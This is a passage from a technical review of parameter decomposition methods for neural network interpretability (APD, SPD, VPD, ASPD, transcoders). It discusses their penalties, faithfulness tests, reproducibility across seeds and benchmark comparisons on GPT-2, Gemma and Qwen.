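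Braun and colleagues acknowledge this fault. They would prefer a measure that stays the same when a network carries out the same algorithm in a different arrangement of layers, and they expect APD to have more trouble with components that span many layers. They speculate that a variant of the local learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory that measures how freely weights can vary without affecting the network's performance, could replace the current measure. SPD and VPD limit every subcomponent to rank one, but this only moves the dependence to the number of active subcomponents, since a mechanism that passes through four matrices counts as at least four.

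The description-length argument also supports the rank penalty less than the formula suggests. The formula adds $\alpha$ bits for every rank of an active component. A reader of Apollo Research's announcement asked why, since recording one number for each component's effect would take $\alpha$ bits whatever its rank. One of the developers replied that the idea was to record the effect of each rank-one piece separately, but conceded that it was unclear why anyone would want those separate numbers. One number per component is enough to decide which components to run. The reader noted that one could still penalise rank as a natural measure of simplicity, but the penalty would then no longer follow from the description-length principle.

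APD's practical version of the penalty also depends on the scale of the weights. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* reports that APD seemed to behave better in some cases with a modified penalty that removes this dependence.

### Sixty-four circuits in eight matrices

A single low-rank matrix can also hide complexity, as in the case of the 64 circuits that SPD's minimality loss does not reward separating. The construction comes from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which shows how to pack many circuits into one network without error, provided that only one runs at a time.

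The construction divides each layer into blocks of neurons. The network receives an input and labels for two blocks, an origin and a target. It loads the input into the origin block, and the target's label adds a large negative bias to every other block in the next layer, so only the target block can be active. The next step sends the result back to the origin block in the same way, and the signal continues to alternate between the two blocks until the circuit finishes. Each pair of blocks can have its own weights for each step, so each pair is a separate circuit.

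In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues use, eight origins and eight targets give the 64 circuits, and every circuit has rank one. If $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 at origin neuron $i$ and zeros elsewhere, $e_j$ does the same for target neuron $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight between them, the eight circuits that start from origin $i$ add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} a_{ij}\, e_j e_i^\top = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{8} a_{ij}\, e_j\Big) e_i^\top$$

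The right-hand side is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The 64 circuits therefore fit into eight rank-one matrices. Whenever the network uses one circuit, it needs only one of the eight matrices, just as it would need one of 64 separate pieces. The matrix's seven unwanted weights have no effect because the negative bias has switched off their targets.

The construction is an extreme case, because it doesn't extend directly to networks that run several circuits at once. But the subcomponents with two unrelated roles suggest that something similar happens in trained models, and Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency penalty because of them.

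### Charging more for frequent use

Under VPD's frequency penalty, subcomponent $c$ adds $s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$ to the loss. When every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is the number of tokens in the batch that need the subcomponent, so each use adds $\log_2(1 + s_c)$. Suppose a batch of 6,400 tokens uses each of the 64 circuits 100 times. If the circuits are combined into eight matrices, each matrix is needed 800 times, and every use adds $\log_2 801 \approx 9.6$. With 64 separate pieces, every use adds $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$. The difference is about $\log_2 8 = 3$ because each combined matrix contains eight circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the frequency penalty half the weight of importance minimality. At that weight, separating the circuits lowers the weighted sum of the two losses by about a quarter.

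They chose the logarithm mainly by trial and error, but they also derive it from description length. Suppose that one stores a subcomponent's weights with $b$ bits of precision. The rounding error is then proportional to $2^{-b}$, and it affects the output on every token that needs the subcomponent. If a small error $\delta$ changes the output by an amount proportional to $\delta^n$, keeping the total damage below a fixed limit requires

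$$b \ge \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s_c + \text{constant}$$

Subcomponents that the network needs more often have longer descriptions. With $n = 2$, for example, a subcomponent needed four times as often takes one more bit for each of its numbers. The derivation assumes that the same error does about the same damage for every subcomponent and on every token, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

The penalty can also split a piece that should stay whole. For example, a subcomponent might read along (1, 1) when its inputs are (1, 0) on 100 tokens and (0, 1) on another 100. Splitting it into a piece that reads (1, 0) and one that reads (0, 1) leaves one active piece per token and lowers the penalty by about 1 for each use. The split is right if the two inputs are unrelated facts that happen to share a neuron. But the penalty falls by the same amount if they are two spellings of a word that the network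 treats alike, and then the single piece describes the network better.

Parameter faithfulness limits such splitting, since each new piece must read a direction that the other inputs don't use, and a 768-dimensional space has at most 768 such directions. Within that limit, the amount of splitting depends on the weight the researcher gives the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too small a weight tends to give fewer subcomponents with more unrelated roles, while a larger weight also makes the whole decomposition sparser.

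### Mechanisms with more than one dimension

Limiting subcomponents to rank one causes the opposite problem for mechanisms that need several dimensions. By Braun and colleagues' argument about feature splitting, a layer that applies one $d$-dimensional linear map should be a single component of rank $d$. VPD can only split it into $d$ rank-one subcomponents. Many other sets would work equally well, as with SPD's split of the identity matrix, so a label for any one subcomponent would describe an arbitrary axis of the map.

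Low rank in a decomposition is weak evidence that the network's mechanism is simple. Chrisman and colleagues used L3D to decompose a network they had trained on 30 inputs in six groups of five. All five inputs in a group were positive or negative together, so each circuit should have had rank five, but rank-one directions represented the network nearly as well as rank-five ones.

The remedy is to find rank-one pieces first and group them afterwards. Apollo Research had already outlined this plan when it announced APD, partly to save computation and partly because limiting the rank had made training more stable. VPD's grouping method searches for the grouping with the shortest description under APD's formula. It starts with each subcomponent in its own group, and counts a group as active on a token if any member has an importance above 0.01. It merges two groups at a time until only one is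 left, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped shortening the description. At each step it chooses at random among the merges that give the shortest descriptions, because always taking the best one can lead to a poor result.

As with APD, the researcher's choice of $\alpha$ decides how often two pieces must be needed together before they merge. For the language model, which has 9,972 live subcomponents, setting $\alpha = 8$ means that two equally frequent rank-one pieces merge if the network needs the second on more than 55% of the tokens where it needs the first. With $\alpha = 60$, the threshold rises to 90%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully. They seldom used the groups because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own.

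The method also compares importances only at the same token. The query and key pieces of an induction head may never act at the same token, so the method could fail to group them even though they work together.

Grouping after training has another drawback. VPD masks each subcomponent separately, so a rank-two mechanism counts as unimportant only if its two subcomponents can be partially removed in any combination without harm. If they formed a single component, both would always shrink by the same amount, and the test would be easier to pass. For example, if the two parts cancel on some input, VPD has to mark both as important, although removing them together would do no harm. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters much in practice. If it does, they think grouping the subcomponents during training could lead to shorter descriptions.

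### Short lists of weights and short descriptions of a computation

All these measures apply to weights, while the researchers want to understand what the network does with them. Weights that are simple by these measures can still interact in complicated ways at the neurons. In VPD's language model, an average of only eight or nine subcomponents per matrix matter at each token. But when several of them feed the same neurons, each neuron responds to the sum of their contributions, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on all the others. A list of the subcomponents leaves out that dependence, which could take far longer to describe than the list itself.

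A preliminary study by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case. The researchers suspect this is because subcomponents that interacted heavily would be hard to remove independently. They consider the evidence far from definitive.

Because of this gap between weights and computation, the VPD paper calls its short descriptions of weights a proxy. Limiting subcomponents to rank one and penalising frequent use is one possible way to encourage simple pieces, and the paper's authors have no reason to think it is the best. The frequency penalty addresses one way in which rank fails to measure complexity, but there may be other, unnoticed ones. There is not yet a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and the paper lists developing one as an open problem.

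## Whether the components are the network's own

A decomposition can be short and accurate and still have nothing to do with the network it describes. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd example. For every input $x$ in the training data, they make up a separate set of weights $\theta_x$ that gives the same output as the network on that input, so that $f(x|\theta_x) = f(x|\theta)$. Each set is one component, with an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all the others. A last component, with an importance of 0 on every input, equals the network's weights minus the sum of the made-up ones, so that all the components add up to the network's weights.

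This decomposition is a lookup table that reproduces every output in the training data using only one component per input. One could build it without looking inside the network, and it would be useless on new inputs. It is the extreme case of the loophole of the unrelated expert networks, with one expert for each input.

### What removal in any combination rules out

If a network doubles its input with a single weight, 2, and the training data has three inputs, the lookup table has three components with weight 2, one for each input, and a fourth with weight −4, so that the weights sum to 2. Each of the first three gives the right output on its own input when the other components are off.

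Like the lookup table for the pentagon directions, this one fails under partial removals. If a second component stays on while the last one is off, the weight is 4, so the network quadruples its input. Training could prevent such errors only by marking all four components as important on every input, which would raise the minimality penalty from 1 to 4. A single component with weight 2 has no error and a penalty of 1, so training should favor it.

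The same requirement allows researchers to combine explanations of single inputs. Let $S_1$ be the set of components that are important on the input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set for $x_2$. On $x_1$, the components that belong only to $S_2$ are unimportant, so switching them on should make no difference. Running both sets together should therefore work on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_1|\theta), \qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_2|\theta)$$

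In the lookup table, two components together quadruple the input, so the combination is wrong on both inputs. With a good decomposition, one could combine explanations of single predictions into an account of one task, such as closing brackets, and gradually extend it to the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's decomposition of CSS processing gives a partial answer. It uses about 90 subcomponents per token and 1,638 in total. When they ran a model made only of these 1,638, all active at every token, its predictions had a KL divergence from the original model's of about 0.6 on CSS and 2 or more on English and other programming languages. The combined subcomponents roughly match the original model on CSS but fail to match it on other text.

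Removing components in any combination guards against invented parts, but it doesn't ensure that a decomposition includes all the real ones. If two mechanisms in a network do the same job, either is enough, and the decomposition can lower its minimality loss by leaving one out. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such duplicates by removing a subcomponent separately from the full model and from a model that contains only the important subcomponents. If the damage is much greater in the second case, some of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents had been compensating for the removal in the full model.

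They checked the test on a small transformer that they had forced to learn a copying task twice, by randomly switching off one of its two attention layers during training. The decomposition missed many of the duplicates. There were also early signs that the CSS decomposition misses duplicates. Someone trying to delete a fact from a model could therefore delete the part the decomposition lists and leave a copy in place.

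### More room, but no more parts

A method that creates components instead of finding the network's own should produce more of them when given more capacity. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model four times, with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents (19,456 to 155,648). In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive at the end, meaning active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. The researchers report the same pattern for VPD and SPD in every other model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a smaller language model. By contrast, transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features used nearly all of them at both sizes.

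This is good evidence that the number of parts doesn't depend on the capacity the researcher provides, unlike in sparse dictionaries, where that dependence makes feature splitting a problem. The number still depends on other choices, such as the weight on the frequency penalty.

A second test, of whether larger decompositions split the parts found by smaller ones, is less convincing than it looks. The researchers compared the write directions of parts in small and large decompositions and counted two parts as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. But a subcomponent can also have few matches because the two runs found different things. When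 two VPD runs differ only in their random seed, a subcomponent's write direction has an average similarity of 0.48 to the closest one in the other run. This is below the cut-off, so many subcomponents would have no match whether or not they had been split.

### Five seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues tested reproducibility directly. They ran VPD with five random seeds, matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run, and averaged the similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

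| What the runs are compared on | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
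| Cross-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.61 |

Untrained subcomponents score about 0.13 on read and write directions because the best of many random matches is above zero. VPD's runs therefore agree far more than chance. But a similarity of 0.5 means that two directions are 60 degrees apart, and Paulo and Belrose counted two autoencoder features as the same only at 0.7 or above. Whole subcomponents score lower still because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of their read and write similarities.

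Transcoders trained in the usual way, on each layer's activations, are much more reproducible than VPD. They lose this advantage when trained on the final output, as VPD is. The final output seems to contain less information than the activations about what happens inside the network. A method can be reproducible and still be wrong, for example if every run merged "blue" and "square" into one component.

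Some disagreement between runs would be harmless, as Vigouroux and Sharkey point out, because a mechanism of rank two or more can be divided into rank-one pieces in more than one way. Sparse autoencoders have a similar ambiguity, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature. If this ambiguity were the main cause of disagreement in VPD, grouping the subcomponents should remove most of the disagreement. Grouping raised the similarity between runs only from 0.28 to 0.32, although the researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully.

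Other causes are more worrying. A run may not have finished converging, or it may have found a different computation that gives the same outputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey also describe a subtler fault they call drift. An attention layer's query and key matrices must use the same code to match queries with keys. If a decomposition rotates the code in both matrices in the same way, the attention scores stay the same, but the directions are no longer the network's. Harmful masks should prevent this, because they can leave one matrix's original weights partly in place while the other has drifted. Yet the write directions of query and key subcomponents were consistently less stable than the rest, which suggests that some drift remains.

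The same researchers ran two consistency tests on the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. They targeted two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". In the first test, two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on the read directions. In the second, they decomposed the model for each prompt alone and compared the results with the decomposition for both. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt decompositions. Of those, 18 matched only in the numpy decomposition, 19 only in the pandas one and 32 in both.

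These results are encouraging, but the task is easier than decomposing the model on all its data. The full decomposition uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute the difference to the lack of variety in two prompts, which lets subcomponents that are always active together, and by the same amount, merge into one. They found the same effect in a toy network with an identity matrix in the middle. When they targeted a single input feature, they recovered only a rank-one piece of the matrix that handled that feature. When they targeted three, they recovered the whole rank-two matrix, so even a faithful decomposition depends on the data as well as the network.

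### Rewiring as a test

A stricter test is to change a component in a way that the training never rewarded and see whether the network responds as the decomposition predicts. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on a 12-layer transformer, where they found 248 subcomponents for the numpy and pandas prompts. They picked two pairs of subcomponents, with each subcomponent serving only one of the prompts, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. On most other tokens its predictions hardly changed, even where the original model would have predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

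They tried only these two pairs, so they didn't select a success from many failures. Memorised phrases are an easy case, as they acknowledge, but a lookup table would have failed. They also ran a decomposition on the two prompts alone, which came close to being a lookup table. It reproduced the completions correctly, but removing any of its subcomponents disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text. Its training had not constrained what the subcomponents did with activations that the two prompts never produce.

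Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report much worse results for VPD on larger models. They compared VPD with their own method on one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. In intruder detection, where guessing scores 0.20, VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 but only 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen. Ignoring small importances, which had helped Bushnaq and colleagues, did not raise the scores on the larger models much above chance.

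They also removed the subcomponents that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the effect stayed confined to that feature. VPD's subcomponents did 0.5 to 0.9 times as well as randomly chosen ones, while the competing method's did 2.7 to 6.7 times as well.

The comparison has weaknesses. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which favours a method that learns features from activations. VPD is also sensitive to its settings, and here its competitors chose them, using 32 subcomponents for one matrix where the original decomposition used eight or nine. Even so, Cao and colleagues have raised a serious doubt about whether VPD's success on a four-layer model will carry over to deeper models. They suggest, plausibly, that the more layers lie between a matrix and the final output, the less information the output gives about how to split the matrix.

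### Noise or a missed mechanism

The search for harmful masks is the most direct test of whether the unimportant parts are really unimportant. VPD fails this test when the search is long, with the KL divergence rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring full robustness would be too strict, because a search can also exploit harmless noise from idle circuits.

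To see how large this effect could be, suppose that 10,000 unimportant parts each shift an output score, half of them by +0.01 and half by −0.01. With all of them on, the shifts cancel. Under random masks, the typical shift is $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000/12} \approx 0.3$. Masks that keep only the positive parts shift the score by 5,000 × 0.01 = 50, so the decomposition fails the test badly even though none of these parts does anything worth explaining.

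Now suppose that the decomposition has overlooked real mechanisms, and that the parts it wrongly calls unimportant are fewer and larger:

| Parts wrongly or rightly called unimportant | Shift from each | Typical shift under random masks | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 100 | ±1 | 2.9 | 50 |
| 4 | ±25 | 14 | 50 |

The worst case is the same in every row. Most people would call the first row noise and the last a missed mechanism, but there is no clear boundary between them. A mechanism spread thinly over many parts of the network would look like noise. The researchers' defence therefore makes the test depend on a judgement about how much damage to tolerate.

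Applying one set of masks to many texts, as the researchers do with 128 texts in their evaluation, reduces the problem. If the direction of each part's shift varies at random from text to text, one set of masks for all 128 could move the score in the invented example by only about 3.5 per text. That is far below 50, though still 12 times the effect of random masks. The searches that found high divergences already had this restriction, so noise is a less plausible explanation for those divergences than it would be for ones found by searching on a single text.

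A clearer test would find harmful masks on one batch of texts and apply them to another. The damage should mostly vanish on the second batch if it came from noise and remain if it came from a faulty decomposition. The masks that VPD uses in training come close to this test because they carry over from one batch to the next. At the end of training, the divergence under these masks was 0.57, compared with 0.24 under random ones. So some of the damage carries over to new text, and the true amount may be larger because the decomposition was trained against those masks.

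Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if the removals people want to make, on the inputs they care about, are unlikely to be harmful. This practical standard works for someone who plans a particular edit and can check the result. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what the network's parts are, because the answer then depends on what people plan to do with them.

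### When sparse coding has one answer

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give two conditions under which sparse dictionary learning must recover the true dictionary. They assume that every data vector has the form $y = Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are the true directions and $a$ has at most $k$ nonzero coefficients.

The first condition is that two different lists of $k$ or fewer coefficients never give the same data vector. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states this in terms of the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, which must be greater than $2k$. The five pentagon directions in the toy model have a spark of 3, because any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so they meet the condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$. For example,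 the sum of two neighbouring directions is −1.62 times the direction opposite them, so the same activation can be written with either two directions or one.

The second condition is that the data are varied enough. If the coefficients are drawn at random, $k + 1$ samples for each possible set of $k$ active directions are sufficient. If both conditions hold, any dictionary of the same size that describes the data with $k$ coefficients per vector must match the true one except in the order and scale of its directions, however it was found.

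Real sparse autoencoders fall far short of these conditions. A dictionary of 24,576 features with 32 active has about $10^{105}$ possible sets of active features, so no dataset could cover them, and *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls the result unsatisfying for this reason. The activations are also never exactly sparse. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data and, in part, to dictionaries larger than the true one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown but requires few features per data point and nearly perpendicular feature directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that autoencoders recover the true features uniquely in the limit where each activation contains just one feature.

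Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) give the most practical version of identifiability in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They require only that separate training runs produce nearly the same features and coefficients, and they find four conditions for this. The reconstruction error must be low, and the data must cover the activations densely. Directions that occur together must be distinct enough for the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of the coefficient vector. The features must also occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together. They also prove that a stable dictionary isn't enough, because two encoders can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different features on the same input.

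Parameter decomposition seems to have no theorem of this kind. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) has the nearest result, which is that the function a typical ReLU network computes determines its weights, except for the order and scale of its neurons. But in parameter decomposition the weights are already known, and the question is how to divide them. The theorem also assumes that two networks agree on every input, whereas a set of components only has to match the network on the inputs that use it. Infinitely many sets of weights match the network on any single input, which is why the lookup table is possible.

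A theorem for parameter decomposition would need to exclude mechanisms that the network always uses together, much as Nelson and colleagues exclude features that always occur together. It would also need to exclude duplicate mechanisms.

In one special case, the theory for activations already gives the answer. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input $x$ by an invertible $d \times d$ matrix, and any change in the result changes the network's output. Split the matrix into $d$ rank-one pieces, so that piece $c$ adds $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ to the result. If removing any amount of an unimportant piece leaves the output unchanged, that piece must contribute nothing, so its reading $v_c \cdot x$ is zero. The important pieces are therefore exactly those with nonzero readings. Because the matrix is invertible, the $d$ readings determine $x$, and $x$ is a sum of $d$ fixed directions weighted by those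 readings.

Finding the split that uses the fewest pieces per input is therefore the same problem as finding the $d$ directions that describe the activations most sparsely, and the theorem of Hillar and Sommer applies to both. In this case, sparse use is the same as activation sparsity. The two differ once a ReLU follows the matrix, because a piece can then have a large reading and still not matter, like the weights of a neuron that stays off. In those cases, parameter decomposition could find structure that a sparse autoencoder would miss, but no one has yet proved that this structure is unique.

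## Combining weights with activations, or training weights to be sparse

A weight matrix can be split in many ways, and VPD selects a split based on how removing pieces changes the network's output. Some other methods use activations to determine which pieces of weight to look for. Others require most individual weights to be zero, either in a rewritten copy of a trained network or in a network trained that way from the start.

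### One sparse code for features and weights

Cao and colleagues published the most direct combination, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), in September 2026. They argue that activations, unlike the weights alone, show which pieces the model uses on real inputs, because activations record what information was present when a piece acted and what the piece wrote. Ideally, each piece would be tied to a few activation features, so that deleting the piece would change only those features, or deleting the features would switch off the piece. Testing this directly would take too long, because with 24,576 pieces and as many features, there are about 604 million pairs to test at every training step.

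ASPD builds the link into its design instead. It trains a sparse encoder on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. For each token, the encoder produces a long list of coefficients $s_c$, of which about 32 on average are not zero. Each coefficient has two jobs. It multiplies a feature direction $d_c$, as in a sparse autoencoder, to help rebuild the residual activation $r$. It also switches on subcomponent $c$ of the weight matrix $W$, which is off whenever the coefficient is zero. If the matrix receives $x$ and produces $y = Wx$, the two reconstructions are

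$$\hat r = \sum_c s_c\, d_c, \qquad \hat y = \sum_{c\,:\,s_c > 0} (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

Training minimises two reconstruction errors, $\|r - \hat r\|^2$ and $\|y - \hat y\|^2$, each scaled by the variance of its target. The second error is local because it compares one matrix's output with its reconstruction, whereas VPD compares the whole model's final predictions.

A transcoder is a special case of this formulation. If we drop the first error, let the encoder read the matrix's own input, and use each read direction $v_c$ as the encoder's direction too, the second formula describes a transcoder with write directions $u_c$. Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method, but this depends on the definition. Braun and colleagues treat it as essential that the pieces sum to the weights. Cao and colleagues' formulation doesn't require this, and nothing in the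 usual training of a transcoder makes its pieces do so.

ASPD leaves out both parameter faithfulness and the ablation losses, so it can accept decompositions that VPD would reject. One example is the lookup table that SPD's random masks were designed to exclude, in which five pieces $f_i f_i^\top$, one for each pentagon direction, replace the identity matrix. Both of ASPD's reconstructions would be perfect, and ASPD would not penalise the pieces for not summing to the identity.

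The lookup table would also mislead someone who used it to edit the weights. According to the decomposition, deleting the first piece affects only the input $f_1$, but subtracting $f_1 f_1^\top$ from the actual matrix also shifts the output for the two neighbouring directions by 0.31 and for the two opposite ones by 0.81.

The local loss doesn't prevent this, because $W$ is linear. If the input is a sparse sum $x = \sum_i a_i d_i$, then the output $y = \sum_i a_i\, W d_i$ has the same few coefficients. Any sparse dictionary for the input therefore gives an equally sparse description of the output, whether or not later layers use those directions separately. So ASPD relies on activation sparsity, and most doubts about sparse autoencoders also apply to it.

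### Results on larger models

The comparison in which VPD did badly on larger models covered four methods, each trained on 2 billion tokens. It used a matrix leading into the neurons of GPT-2 small, one leading out of the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen 3 8B. The table gives the intruder detection scores, where chance is 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
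|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD with the local loss added | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD's subcomponents also overlapped more on the larger models. On Gemma, a pair of its subcomponents shared on average 44% of the tokens on which either was active, compared with 3% for ASPD.

Intruder detection tests ASPD's encoder more than its weights. A subcomponent counts as active when its coefficient is positive, so the judge sees the texts that activate a dictionary feature. Replacing the trained read and write directions with random numbers would not change the score. The same is true of scores based on VPD's importances, but VPD's ablation losses link those importances to the effect of removing weights.

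A second test bears more directly on the weights. The researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and found the feature that each subcomponent affected most. A language model then rated, from 1 to 3, how similar the texts that activated the two were. ASPD scored 1.02 points above random pairings on GPT-2, 0.30 on Gemma and 0.61 on Qwen, while VPD scored 0.31, −0.02 and 0.17. So ASPD's subcomponents tend to write information related to what activates them, though the link is weak on Gemma.

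In the editing test, where VPD did no better than random edits, ASPD did best on Qwen. It confined the change to a single target feature 6.7 times as well as a random edit did, and to sets of up to 50 features 11.1 times as well. But with single targets, only 5.3% of the total change on Qwen fell on the chosen feature, and the shares on GPT-2 and Gemma were 4.0% and 1.3%. The single-matrix transcoder nearly matched ASPD on Qwen, at 5.0%, but its ratio was only 2.5 because random edits to its pieces were better confined than random edits to ASPD's.

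### Whether VPD had a fair test

The matching test, like the editing test, uses sparse autoencoder features as its standard, which favours methods that learn from activations. Cao and colleagues also chose the settings for VPD, and used the same weight for its importance penalty on all three models, although the method is very sensitive to this weight. VPD's developers trained it on more than six times as many tokens and decomposed all the layers at once.

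VPD didn't strictly have to meet the stated average of 32 active pieces either, because the training rule that holds the number near 32 applied only to the versions with the local loss. When the researchers added the rule to plain VPD to check whether this mattered, the intruder score fell slightly, to 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen.

Ignoring importances below 0.1 raises VPD's score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's. With the same cutoff, the version with the local loss reaches 0.38 and 0.34 on the larger models, still well below ASPD. The gap is therefore smaller than in the headline results, but none of the variants closed it.

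Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* when they applied VPD to one matrix in the ninth layer of GPT-2. VPD's predictions improved slowly and plateaued before they were accurate enough to compare with the other methods. A version trained on the matrix's own output did reach the required accuracy. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but both got poor results from VPD's final-output loss on a single matrix.

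Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" to models people care about. The related-work section in the October 2026 version of their paper mentions neither ASPD nor the method of Yan and colleagues, so it doesn't give their view of these results. A decisive test would be for VPD's developers to decompose an entire deeper model, using settings they consider adequate.

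Cao and colleagues' case for dropping the two VPD losses is weaker than their case for the local loss. Adding parameter faithfulness to the transcoder lowered its intruder score from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Adding random ablations lowered it to 0.18 and 0.22, about the level of guessing. They didn't try either loss on ASPD. A lower score also doesn't show that a requirement is wrong, because pieces that don't have to be faithful to the network may produce tidier groups of texts. The researchers concede that the ablation loss encourages pieces that people can edit independently and guards against feature splitting, and they leave adding it to ASPD for future work.

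### A known circuit in the weights

ASPD can also trace a computation through several layers. Cao and colleagues applied it to all 72 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 small at once, with 6,144 subcomponents for each matrix. They studied the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Other researchers had worked out in 2022 which attention heads matter for this task, and the decomposition adds an account of the weights within those heads.

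- In the fourth layer, a head at the second "John" attends to the first "John". One of its output subcomponents responds to repeated names and tokens.
- In the fifth layer, a head marks "went" as a word that follows a name. A head in the sixth layer uses this mark when "John" appears again.
- In the ninth layer, a head receives both signals. From the final "to", it attends to the second "John", using a query subcomponent for prepositions and a key subcomponent that responds more strongly to repeated names. Deleting this pair from the weights greatly reduced the attention.
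- In the tenth layer, another head attends to "Mary" from the final "to". Its output favours female names and suppresses male ones.

To check the labels, the researchers built test sequences of random tokens and of repeated names. The subcomponent for repeated tokens had the highest score of its kind on the random tokens and the second-highest on the names. But the researchers already knew which heads to examine, so the result doesn't show that ASPD could find an unknown circuit. They also checked only how the deletions affected attention patterns, not whether the model still answered "Mary".

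The researchers found no subcomponent specific to "Mary", or to the token after "John". Much of their account depends on gender, which would not help with a sentence about Mary and Anna. Several subcomponents seem to represent "token after a name", though only a few of them matter. The researchers suggest that this may be due to feature splitting, which one would expect from a method without ablation losses.

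### Connections that the model doesn't need

Even with the right features, the connections between them can be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied this at Anthropic in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They described the model by its "virtual weights", each giving the strength of the direct connection between two parts, such as an input token and an output token. The 4,096 tokens give about 16.8 million direct connections from input tokens to output tokens. But each token has only 256 numbers as an input and 256 as an output, about 2.1 million in all, so the model can't set every connection independently, and strengthening a useful one also changes others.

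Some of these side effects are large. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, meaning one that is useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

They measured each connection's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how far the output would move, in KL divergence, if they removed the connection, and helpfulness is how much the loss would rise. The connection to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN", because other paths outweigh it, and its helpfulness is negative. The size of a virtual weight predicted both measures poorly, although the largest weights of some features, such as one for Chinese text, were useful.

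The researchers then asked whether removing interference would leave a sparse, readable model. Their full description, which uses a transcoder for the neurons, has about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But in a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of all the virtual weights, or 8 million, which is nearly three times as many weights as the original model has. The connections are therefore still dense in this description, and the researchers suspect that a better choice of features would make them sparser.

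Turner and colleagues expect the same kind of interference between the pieces from APD and VPD, because those pieces also communicate through the residual stream. Even if every matrix were split correctly, researchers would therefore still have to decide which connections between the pieces matter.

### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Yan and colleagues put the sparsity in the weights themselves. Their method, sparse weight decomposition (SWD), replaces a dense matrix $W$ with a product $AB$ in which most entries of $A$ and $B$ are zero. It minimises the error on a sample of the model's activations $h$:

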